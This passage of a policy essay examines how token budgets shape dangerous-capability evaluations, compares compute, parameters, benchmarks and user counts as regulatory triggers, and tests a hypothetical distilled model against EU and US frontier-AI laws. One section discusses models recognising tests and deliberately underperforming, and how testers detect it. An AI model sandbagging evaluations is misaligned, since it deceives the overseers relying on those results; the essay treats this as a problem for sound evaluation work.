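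Even this plateau applied only to a single long run. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the share of HealthBench questions on which a model passed a set mark rose from 50% to 78%. Someone who couldn't tell which answer was best wouldn't get all of that benefit, but an expert might. A flat curve for one long run therefore doesn't rule out gains from many shorter ones.

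Results on software tasks are mixed. When METR quadrupled the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed, and AISI cites METR's work as a sign that its own findings may not hold for all software tasks. But joelbkr recalls that METR's researchers expected scores on a set of machine-learning research tasks to level off as they allowed more attempts, and that the scores never quite did.

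The effect of a larger budget can also differ between attack and defence. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets raised scores on an offensive security benchmark but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive one. One benchmark of each kind is too little evidence to conclude that cheap tokens favour attackers, but a developer shouldn't assume that offensive scores will stay flat because defensive scores do.

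A model may also level off because it lacks one skill. In tests on The Last Ones with 100 million tokens per run, AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A small budget would have made the two models look equal. If most runs stop at the same step, a missing skill is a more likely cause than a lack of tokens, and the tester can check by starting the model just past that step. This check matters for safety because a human attacker could supply the missing step.

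When a test is too easy, the curve flattens near the top. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens in its long-running trend partly because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for AISI to calculate their horizons. The limit keeps the trend comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models can do. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. METR has the same problem and marks any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

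New tests don't stay hard for long. After Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, AISI built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. A perfect score gives another lower bound, because the model might be able to do harder tasks. These tests may stay useful for longer with a small model such as S, but its developer still needs some tasks that S can't do.

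The most awkward possibility is that a model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. A larger budget wouldn't reveal this, because the model would fail at any budget and the curve would look like an ordinary plateau. Testers can't assume that every model is unaware of being tested, though some seem to be. METR found, for example, that GPT-5 often ended its runs by offering further help to a user who didn't exist.

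A model that is holding back might fail easy steps after completing harder ones, abandon a working approach for no reason, or do better when the task looks more like real use. A score alone doesn't show these signs, so testers have to read the run records, as AISI does for its agent evaluations. They can also fine-tune a copy of the model on similar tasks and test it again. If a little training produces a large jump in the score, the original model may already have had the ability, and the developer should treat the higher curve as more accurate.

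## Choosing the measure that best tracks danger

Testing at several token budgets gives the best evidence about a model like S, but nobody can test every model that way. At least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A regulator needs a measure that is easy to obtain to choose which models to test, and then an accurate one to decide what to do about them.

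### Seven measures compared

Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible measures in 2024. They gave training compute only a "medium" for its correlation with risk, below capability evaluations and direct estimates of risk. But compute was the only measure available to a developer before training that they also rated high for ease of measurement, resistance to gaming and ease of outside checking. The table compares the measures a regulator is most likely to consider, taking into account what has changed since 2024.

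| Measure | Known before training | Cheap | Hard to game | Follows capability | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Yes | Yes | Partly | Weakly | A small model trained on a great deal of data |
| Training compute | Yes | Yes | Partly | Well among models trained alike | A small model taught by a stronger one |
| Combined log measure | Only with an assumed inference budget | Yes, once someone has measured the weights | Partly | Untested on dangerous tasks | A model that gains from a new scaffold |
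| General benchmark index | No | Fairly | No | Well on average | A model with one dangerous skill |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | No | No | Partly | Best, for the danger tested | A danger nobody tested, or a model that holds back |
| Developer spending | Roughly | Yes, if disclosed | Partly | Weakly for any one model | A cheap model from a small company |
| Number of users | No | Yes, for hosted models | Mostly | No | A capable model with few users |

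Compute is only "partly" resistant to gaming because developers now have several ways around a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* cites four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and using more inference compute than usual.

The combined log measure of training and inference compute covers the fourth of those routes, but nobody has published how to weight the two for dangerous tasks. Effective compute has a similar problem because its value depends on the benchmark used to calculate it. Heim and Koessler think it could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but for now they recommend it only for companies' internal use.

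A general benchmark index combines many tests into one score. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5.2 scores 152.0 (uncertainty range 149.0 to 157.0) and GPT-5.1 scores 150.3 (148.8 to 152.0). A legal cut-off of 151 would separate the two models, even though the difference between their scores may be noise. The range for GPT-5.2 spans 8 points, which Epoch AI describes as about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

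A narrower index tracks danger more closely. Epoch AI built one from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model turns a software flaw into a working attack. On this index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. An index like this is a good way to choose models for a full cyber evaluation, but it doesn't cover biology.

Spending identifies companies better than it identifies models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Renting the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $70 million in 2024, or about 0.7% of that quarter's spending. This shows that Anthropic could afford a great many such runs, but not which of its models is dangerous. Spending would also have been a poor guide to R1, because DeepSeek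 spent so little turning V3's base model into it.

The number of users measures a model's reach rather than its capability. A 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, led by Paul Röttger and Dirk Hovy, proposes it as a sign of systemic risk under the AI Act. The concern, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, is that even an unremarkable model could spread bias or misinformation if millions of people use it every day. Providers would report monthly user numbers, which most already track. The Act allows for this because its annex of criteria includes registered users and presumes a high market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

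The number of users is a sensible measure for harms that grow with use, but a bad one for weapons or cyber attacks, where a single user may be enough to cause the harm. It also doesn't account for a model that someone steals before release, as Heim and Koessler point out. Developers of open-weight models can't count users once people run their own copies.

### The dispute over compute

Heim and Koessler argue that any first filter has to work early and cheaply, which rules out capability tests and user numbers. Regulators in other fields already use first filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site in detail. The EU's Digital Services Act uses 45 million monthly users to decide which platforms must assess their own risks.

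They would count only pre-training compute, because that is what scaling laws describe. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, excluding a small robotics model. They suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for later improvements. Lowering the European threshold to 10^24 would cover S, whose pre-training alone took 2.9 × 10^24.

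In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) makes the main case against compute, arguing that its relationship with risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities appear at which scale. If that is right, nobody can know whether an order of magnitude is a sensible buffer. It might be far too small for one danger and needlessly large for another.

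Cohere, the AI company whose research lab Hooker headed at the time, turns this into advice for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The primer says thresholds work well in medicine and aviation because good evidence ties the number to the harm, as with low birth weight. The AI thresholds have no such evidence behind them and only mark roughly how much compute the most advanced models had used. Cohere also gives examples of small models outperforming large ones, such as Llama-3 8B over Falcon 180B and Aya 23 8B over BLOOM 176B. It expects developers to game a threshold, and it worries that attention to the largest models will draw resources away from harms that are already happening.

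Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper misjudges what the thresholds are for. They accept that compute is a crude proxy but point out that the laws mostly use it to require reports and tests. They also expect post-training to raise the capabilities of all models without changing their ranking much. They doubt it will let a model skip several generations of scaling, and some methods work better on larger models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first.

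Cohere's examples are weaker than they look because they compare parameter counts, and the small models are newer than the large ones they beat. They show that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, but not that compute is a bad guide to models of the same age. The primer also says that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds. That was true of 10^26 but not of 10^25, which Inflection-2's developer had already reported reaching.

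But parts of Heim and Koessler's case have also become weaker. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, but OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, later the same year. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning no longer reliably use only a small amount of compute, as Cursor's Composer 1.5 shows. Even among leading models, more compute no longer guarantees the best performance. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

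Hooker argues persuasively that compute is a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler still make a good case for regulators using it before a model exists, provided that something else catches dangerous models below the compute threshold.

### How many models each line catches

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that it estimated had used at least 10^25 FLOP. It put two of them, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, above 10^26.

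Other counts can differ from this one. Epoch AI found another 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 but couldn't rule out. It labelled only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, because most developers of closed models disclose too little. It also counts each training run once, however many models come from it, so V3 and R1 would be a single entry. Counting each released version separately, as a law might, would give a much higher number. Three of the 33 are video generators, which are unlikely to help anyone break into a network.

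The number will grow quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the totals for the end of 2028:

| Line | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year. Epoch AI separately projected how many models would exceed 10^26, counting only notable ones. It expected about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A constant growth rate between those dates gives about 105 at the end of 2028, well within Kumar and Manning's range. Both forecasts date from spring 2025, and the numbers could be lower if companies keep putting compute into experiments and smaller models instead of very large training runs.

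Compute thresholds are falling behind the frontier. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so the European threshold of 10^25 marked its lower edge. The largest known training run is now Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, which is 50 times the European threshold. That threshold originally picked out the most advanced models, but it now also covers many models well behind them.

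A regulator with a fixed number of staff might prefer a threshold that rises with the compute of the largest training run. Epoch AI's median projection is that only 11 new models in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, and Kumar and Manning also find that the count stays fairly stable under a relative threshold. But such a threshold tracks competition between developers instead of danger. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a model that matches today's largest run would fall below a tenth of the largest run in about 17 months, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

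### A small screening test

DeepSeek's paper on R1 allows a rough check of how often the two lines would have picked the right models. It reports scores on the same test, GPQA Diamond, for ten models whose training compute is known or can be estimated. The test covers graduate-level science, which is part of what someone would need from a model to develop a weapon, but it doesn't measure dangerous skills directly.

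| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters used per token | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.5 billion | 33.8% |
| Llama 8B, distilled from R1 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 8 billion | 49.0% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 7 billion | 49.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled from R1 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 14 billion | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 37 billion | 59.1% |
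| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 32 billion | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 37 billion | 71.5% |
| Llama 70B, distilled from R1 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 70 billion | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Not disclosed | 49.9% |
| o1 | About 4 × 10^25 | Not disclosed | 75.7% |

The figures for GPT-4o and the Llama models are Epoch AI's. Those for the Qwen models are scaled down from its estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B, on the assumption that Alibaba trained every size on the same amount of data. Epoch AI says only that o1 is above 10^25, so the table's entry for o1 is based on the assumption that OpenAI built it from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra compute.

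Suppose the regulator wants to examine every model that scores at least 60%. Four of the ten do: R1, o1 and the two largest students.

| Line | Models flagged | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 | 0 | 2 |

At 10^25 FLOP, the filter correctly flags o1, unnecessarily flags GPT-4o, and misses R1 and its two largest distilled models. With a pass mark of 70%, it misses only R1 but still flags GPT-4o unnecessarily. Counting R1's training compute towards its distilled models wouldn't get them flagged, because even the largest would reach only 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

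These counts are too small to give reliable error rates. Six of the ten models were distilled from R1, which biases the sample towards misses, and only two models are above the EU's compute threshold. The scores are also from early 2025. The compute figure for GPT-4o is partly circular, because Epoch AI estimated it from the model's benchmark scores.

Compute ranked the models well only when they shared a training recipe. The six students fall in the same order by compute as by score, with an average gain of about 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute. DeepSeek trained them all in the same way, so they differed mainly in the size and training of the models it started from. But GPT-4o used about 11 times as much compute as the 32-billion-parameter student and scored 12 points lower, because it had no reasoning training.

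Epoch AI tested its method by hiding the compute of models whose totals it knew and estimating them from benchmark scores. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, which is good enough to sort models into broad classes. For Qwen-2.5 72B, though, the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models like o1, since their scores may relate to compute differently.

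Reasoning training is now common, so compute might track danger better in a sample of current models. The improvement would last until some developers adopted another new method and others didn't.

### Parameters and consumer machines

Among the eight open models in the screening test, a threshold of 30 billion parameters per token would do as well as the one at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, with no misses and one false alarm. But parameters are generally a worse measure than compute. V3 and R1 have the same number of parameters, yet they score 12 points apart. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the parameter count of either of its models. A mixture-of-experts design can multiply a model's total parameters without making it much more capable, and a developer can remove parameters from a finished model, often with little loss of capability.

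The number of parameters does indicate who can run a model. At 4 bits per parameter, a common level of compression, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single high-end consumer graphics card, which has 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3.5-397B would need about 200 gigabytes. A small model can therefore run on a machine that no cloud company or regulator can see, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that distillation is moving more use onto such private hardware.

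Results on the screening test, GPQA Diamond, suggest that models of that size aren't always years behind leading commercial models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Within eight months, R1's 14-billion-parameter student, which compresses to about 7 gigabytes and can run on a home computer, beat it by 9 points. The student was still well behind the best models, scoring 17 points below o1, and one science test can't show that it had caught up in general. Compression may also have reduced its accuracy slightly.

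More recent estimates cover open-weight models of any size:

| Source | What it measures | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's earlier range for the lag between open-weight and closed models was 6 to 10 months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The Lyptus figure comes from a 291-task study, also described by The Decoder, in which the length of cyber tasks the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag Lyptus found is the same as this doubling time, so open-weight models could manage tasks about half as long as closed ones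 could.

Models that run on one consumer machine are a subset of open-weight models, so their lag can't be shorter than these figures. It is probably a good deal longer, because the best open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, one of the strongest, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A regulator who sees a closed model reach a dangerous level should expect an open-weight model to reach it within months, and shouldn't treat a small parameter count as proof that a model is harmless. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, which is a good reason to keep measuring it.

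### The hard case of biology

General size thresholds work worst in biology. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. Specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, according to a study that Heim and Koessler cite, so a threshold designed for chatbots would miss them all.

The revoked American order dealt with this by setting a second, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or protein sequences. It required reports on any such model trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. By July 2024, one model had probably crossed the lower threshold.

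Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the lower line made sense. They distinguish tools built for one task, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, from biological language models trained on a lot of sequence data, such as ESM3. There is little evidence that more compute reliably makes task-specific tools more capable, and data quality matters much more. Compute might be a better guide to the capability of biological language models, but there is also little research on how they scale.

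The 10^23 FLOP threshold could also cover small organisations that a higher one would exempt. If renting the chips for 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, 10^23 cost about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. The threshold also depends on what "primarily" means. If that means more than half, a developer could add enough ordinary text to a biological dataset to bring the sequences below half, and only the 10^26 threshold would then apply.

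Still, the order was right to consider the data as well as compute. The 6ND rule counts training tokens regardless of their content. Suppose that 0.1% of S's 15 trillion training tokens dealt with dangerous biology. If the developer had replaced those 15 billion tokens with text about gardening, S's compute total would be the same. S might know far less about pathogens, but no measure of size would show the difference. Cohere lists the make-up of the training data among the influences on risk that compute leaves out.

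Filtering the data in this way could make a large model safer than one would expect from its compute, but the developer has to show that it did. A user could restore some of the missing knowledge by fine-tuning an open-weight model, or supply it through a search tool. Filtering a student model's own data may also fail if, as Anthropic claims, the student can still pick up biological capability from its teacher. So a tester should question the filtered model about the removed subjects, then fine-tune a copy on them and test it again.

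Regulators would do better to use several measures for biology than to look for a single one. They can use the type of data and the tool's purpose to decide which specialised models deserve a closer look. General-purpose models of any size need tests of what they would add to a misuser's knowledge.

### A filter needs a different measure from a finding

The best measure depends on what happens to the models it flags. A simple calculation shows why Heim and Koessler want better evidence than compute before a regulator imposes costly requirements. If a requirement would reliably prevent the harm, it is worth imposing when:

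chance that the model is dangerous × harm prevented > cost of the requirement

Suppose, for illustration, that a full evaluation costs $100,000, keeping a model off the market costs its developer $100 million, and a dangerous model would cause $1 billion in harm. Testing is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.01%, while keeping it off the market is worthwhile only if that chance is above 10%. Training compute, which is known before training starts, is often enough to judge that the chance exceeds 0.01%, but judging that it exceeds 10% takes evidence about the model itself.

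Testing is affordable enough to be practical. Running 71 cyber tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 at AISI's average of about $10 for a long run, although staff and preparation would cost much more. If testing cost $100,000 per model, covering all 165 models in the median forecast for 2028 would cost $16.5 million.

A regulator should therefore judge a filter mainly by the share of dangerous models it catches. In the screening test, the line at 10^25 caught one of the four dangerous models, and the line at 3 × 10^24 caught all four. A finding that a model is dangerous should instead be judged by the share of flagged models that really are dangerous. Even with the lower line, only four of the six flagged models were dangerous, which would be a poor basis for keeping a model off the market.

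Adding a quick second filter after training is more efficient than continuing to lower the compute threshold. A regulator could use compute to choose which planned models to watch, then use published benchmark scores and the identity of any teacher to find models that compute missed. S falls below a threshold of 10^25, but its teacher is above it. That is enough reason to test S, but not to restrict it. To decide whether to restrict S, the regulator needs its capability curve on the dangerous tasks.

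## Writing a trigger into law

None of the laws that use size as a trigger would automatically require the developer of S to test it for dangerous capabilities. S's total of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP is about a third of the European threshold and less than a twentieth of the American one. In Europe, officials can still bring a smaller model into the category because of what it can do. The American state laws have no such provision, and a bill before Congress would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

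### The European presumption

The AI Act defines its systemic-risk category by capability and uses training compute as evidence of that capability. Article 51 covers general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument.

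The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria in the Act's annex include the model's number of parameters, the quality and size of its training data, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it has access to and its number of users. In deciding whether to designate S, the Commission could therefore consider a good scaffold or skills learned from a teacher, which barely affect a compute total. The annex doesn't mention run-time computation, but benchmark results depend on it.

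Somebody has to notice S first, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with this year's amendments marked, sets out one way this could happen. A scientific panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, if it suspects that a model meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must give facts and reasons. The Commission can then request documents, have experts evaluate the model, and ask for access to it, including its source code. This could work for S, but the panel would first need some evidence of S's abilities.

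The European Union amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes as later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. The compute presumption appears to have survived, since *Beyond Training* (September 2026) lists it as in force at 10^25 FLOP.

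As adopted in 2024, Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law.

### One definition in three states

California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York and Illinois followed with laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as sharing a core template.

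The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Because integer operations count, a developer can't lower its total by doing some of the arithmetic in integers.

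Anyone who trains such a model must publish a basic transparency report when releasing it and report serious incidents. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates has annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first such requirement in any state. In an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits start in 2028.

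Capability matters in these laws only after a model has passed the compute threshold. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it has to cover only the developer's frontier models. It wouldn't have to cover S, even if a company with billions of dollars in revenue released it. The earlier Illinois text encourages, but doesn't require, frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models.

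California's legislators knew that the threshold might miss dangerous models. They wrote in a finding in the law, quoted in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may be needed then.

New York originally tried to cover some of those models. The version the governor signed in December 2025 also applied to models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). After negotiating changes with lawmakers, the governor signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment removed the distillation clause, along with a separate requirement that a frontier model cost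 more than $100 million in compute, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

The removed clause would not have covered S. At 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, S's teacher was too small to be a frontier model under New York law. S also fell below the clause's $5 million minimum. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, generating the teacher's examples and fine-tuning S on them would cost about $41,000, and even S's entire training would cost only about $2.5 million. Most distillation costs less than $5 million, so the clause would not have covered it either. Removing the clause still matters, because New York's law now has no provision that a later amendment could extend to cheaper distillation.

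The states can't easily update the number either. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, SB 53 provides for regular recommendations on updating its definitions. New York's new AI office must recommend any changes to the law in yearly reports from 2028. In both states, the legislature would have to vote again to adopt the recommendations.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal government has no compute threshold in force. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that a recent executive order on voluntary testing left it to the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count.

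The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a binding threshold. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23 with support from both parties. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action as of September 9.

The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold and also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

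| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework and yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

A developer must meet both conditions to enter a tier. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but had no product to sell would not count as large, however capable its models were.

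The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or release after finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This power depends on evidence about the model itself, as a restrictive measure should. But it applies only to frontier models, so officials couldn't use it against S even if tests showed that S was dangerous.

The bill comes closest to covering changes after training when it defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model that requires a new risk assessment. Examples include releasing the model's parameters, allowing users to fine-tune it and adding a feature. A new scaffold or a much larger token budget might qualify, depending on criteria that officials would have to write within 180 days. Models below 10^26 FLOP are exempt here too.

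### Model S under each rule

| Rule | Compute threshold | S's position | Result for S |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 35% of the threshold | No presumption, but the Commission could designate it |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 operations | 3.5% | Not covered |
| New York's original distillation clause | Teacher above 10^26, cost above $5 million | Fails both tests | Not covered |
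| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations | 3.5% | Not covered |
| MIRI's proposed treaty | 10^24 FLOP in total, 10^23 in post-training | 3.5 and 6 times the limits | Prohibited |

Developers can plan their work to stay below most numerical thresholds, in ways that researchers have already documented.

The treaty is the only rule in the table that would stop S, and it would do so without anyone having tested S. A middle approach would require testing S without prohibiting it.

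### Moving the threshold up or down

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. They would have to review it at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish their reasons. The threshold is supposed to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and no others. Officials would have to take into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency, which are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions.

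Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Barnett concludes that if dangerous models become trainable below a threshold, it has to come down. If a level of ability takes C FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then:

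compute needed after t years = C ÷ g^t

Suppose a dangerous ability now takes 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how much compute the ability would take by the bill's next review, and how long until a budget the size of S's would be enough.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Time until S's budget is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | About 3 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | About 10 months |

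If danger begins at 10^26 today, then even at the slower rate, the threshold would miss dangerous models with a ninth of that compute by the time officials reviewed it. But nobody knows whether danger begins there. If it begins much higher, the threshold could stay where it is for several years and still catch every dangerous model.

As hardware gets cheaper, more developers can afford to cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. If the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, a 10^26 run that cost about $70 million in 2024 will cost about $18 million in 2028. Kumar and Manning's median forecast has 81 models above the threshold by the end of that year. Many will be far from the frontier, and a regulator that had to examine all of them closely would have less time for the few that mattered most.

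The bill's spending tiers already address much of that problem. A small company with one model just above 10^26 would have to publish reports, but it wouldn't need an audit or a licensed assessor. The bill also lets officials reduce the burden further by raising the revenue and spending limits, but they would have no comparable way to respond to better algorithms.

There is a reasonable case for the one-way rule. Members of Congress may not want an official to extend the law to companies they never meant to cover, and developers need to know the rules before they start a long training run. But the bill already delays any change until at least 180 days after publication, and the same delay could apply to lowering the threshold. Congress could lower it itself, but only by passing another law.

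The rule might also make officials reluctant to raise the threshold, since it isn't clear that they could undo a mistaken increase. And states might not be able to compensate for a threshold that was too high. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of this kind of law.

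An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan was more flexible. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have had a federal official recommend each year whether to update the key definitions, and the updates would not have been limited to increases. That would be a better starting point, though recommendations alone may be too slow. In Europe, the Commission can raise or lower the number itself, which suits a quantity that changes with both algorithms and hardware.

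Regulators can't keep lowering even a flexible threshold indefinitely. If the Commission cut the European threshold threefold each year to match the slower estimate, the threshold would cover S after about a year and reach 10^23 FLOP after about four. Hundreds of models had already passed that level by May 2025, so regulators will need a way to identify the dangerous small models without examining all the others.

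### A threshold relative to the largest run

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run, Grok 4's, would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 14 times S's total. Setting the threshold this way would keep the number of covered models fairly stable.

Such a rule would be awkward to administer. Developers often keep their compute secret, so a company might not know whether its own model was covered. One very large run could also release every other developer from its duties. If a company trained a model with ten times Grok 4's compute, Grok 4 would be at the new threshold, and every model trained with less compute than Grok 4 would fall below it the same day. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by announcing the threshold once a year, but the exemptions would still make little sense.

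A law could use a fixed threshold to determine who must file reports and run standard tests. A relative threshold is better for choosing which models should get the most intensive tests and most of government testers' time.

### A combined measure of training and inference

A law could instead limit the weighted sum of training and inference compute, using the same reference token budget for every model. But the inference term would then add the same amount to every model's total.

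For example, Ord's weight of 0.7 and a budget 100 times the usual one add 0.7 × 2, or 1.4, orders of magnitude to every model's total. This has the same effect as dividing the training threshold by 25. The European threshold would fall to 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cover S along with many harmless models. The law would be more complicated but would still rank models in the same order as training compute does.

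A combined measure would be better than a lower threshold only if it reflected how well each model uses the extra tokens, and only tests can show that. Ruiloba Portilla recommends the simpler approach of allowing for possible gains from inference when setting the training threshold.

### Capability as the trigger

A trigger based on capability measures the danger more directly, but the law has to specify how to test for the capability. Whether a model "can carry out a network attack" depends on the tasks, the scaffold, the token budget and the required success rate. In the example from the section on testing, S scored 17.5% with 10 million tokens and passed the 20% danger line with 14 million. If the law didn't state a token budget, S's developer and the regulator could both run honest tests and disagree about whether the law applied.

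A developer can't know whether its model has a dangerous capability until it tests the model, so a duty to test can't depend on the result. And if a bad result brings new obligations, the developer has a reason to test lightly. The duty to test therefore needs a separate trigger that is easy to check.

*Beyond Training* cites a proposal by Pacchiardi and colleagues to classify models under the European Act by their performance in four areas of cognitive ability. Their method would probably identify capable models more accurately than compute does, but a regulator would still need a reason to test S.

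A filter that must not miss dangerous models should also join its conditions with "or" rather than "and". The state laws impose their strictest duties only if a model is large *and* its developer has high revenue, so each condition removes some models. European law covers a model if it is large *or* if the Commission finds it comparable to the most advanced ones, so it can reach smaller models too.

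### Regulating the developer

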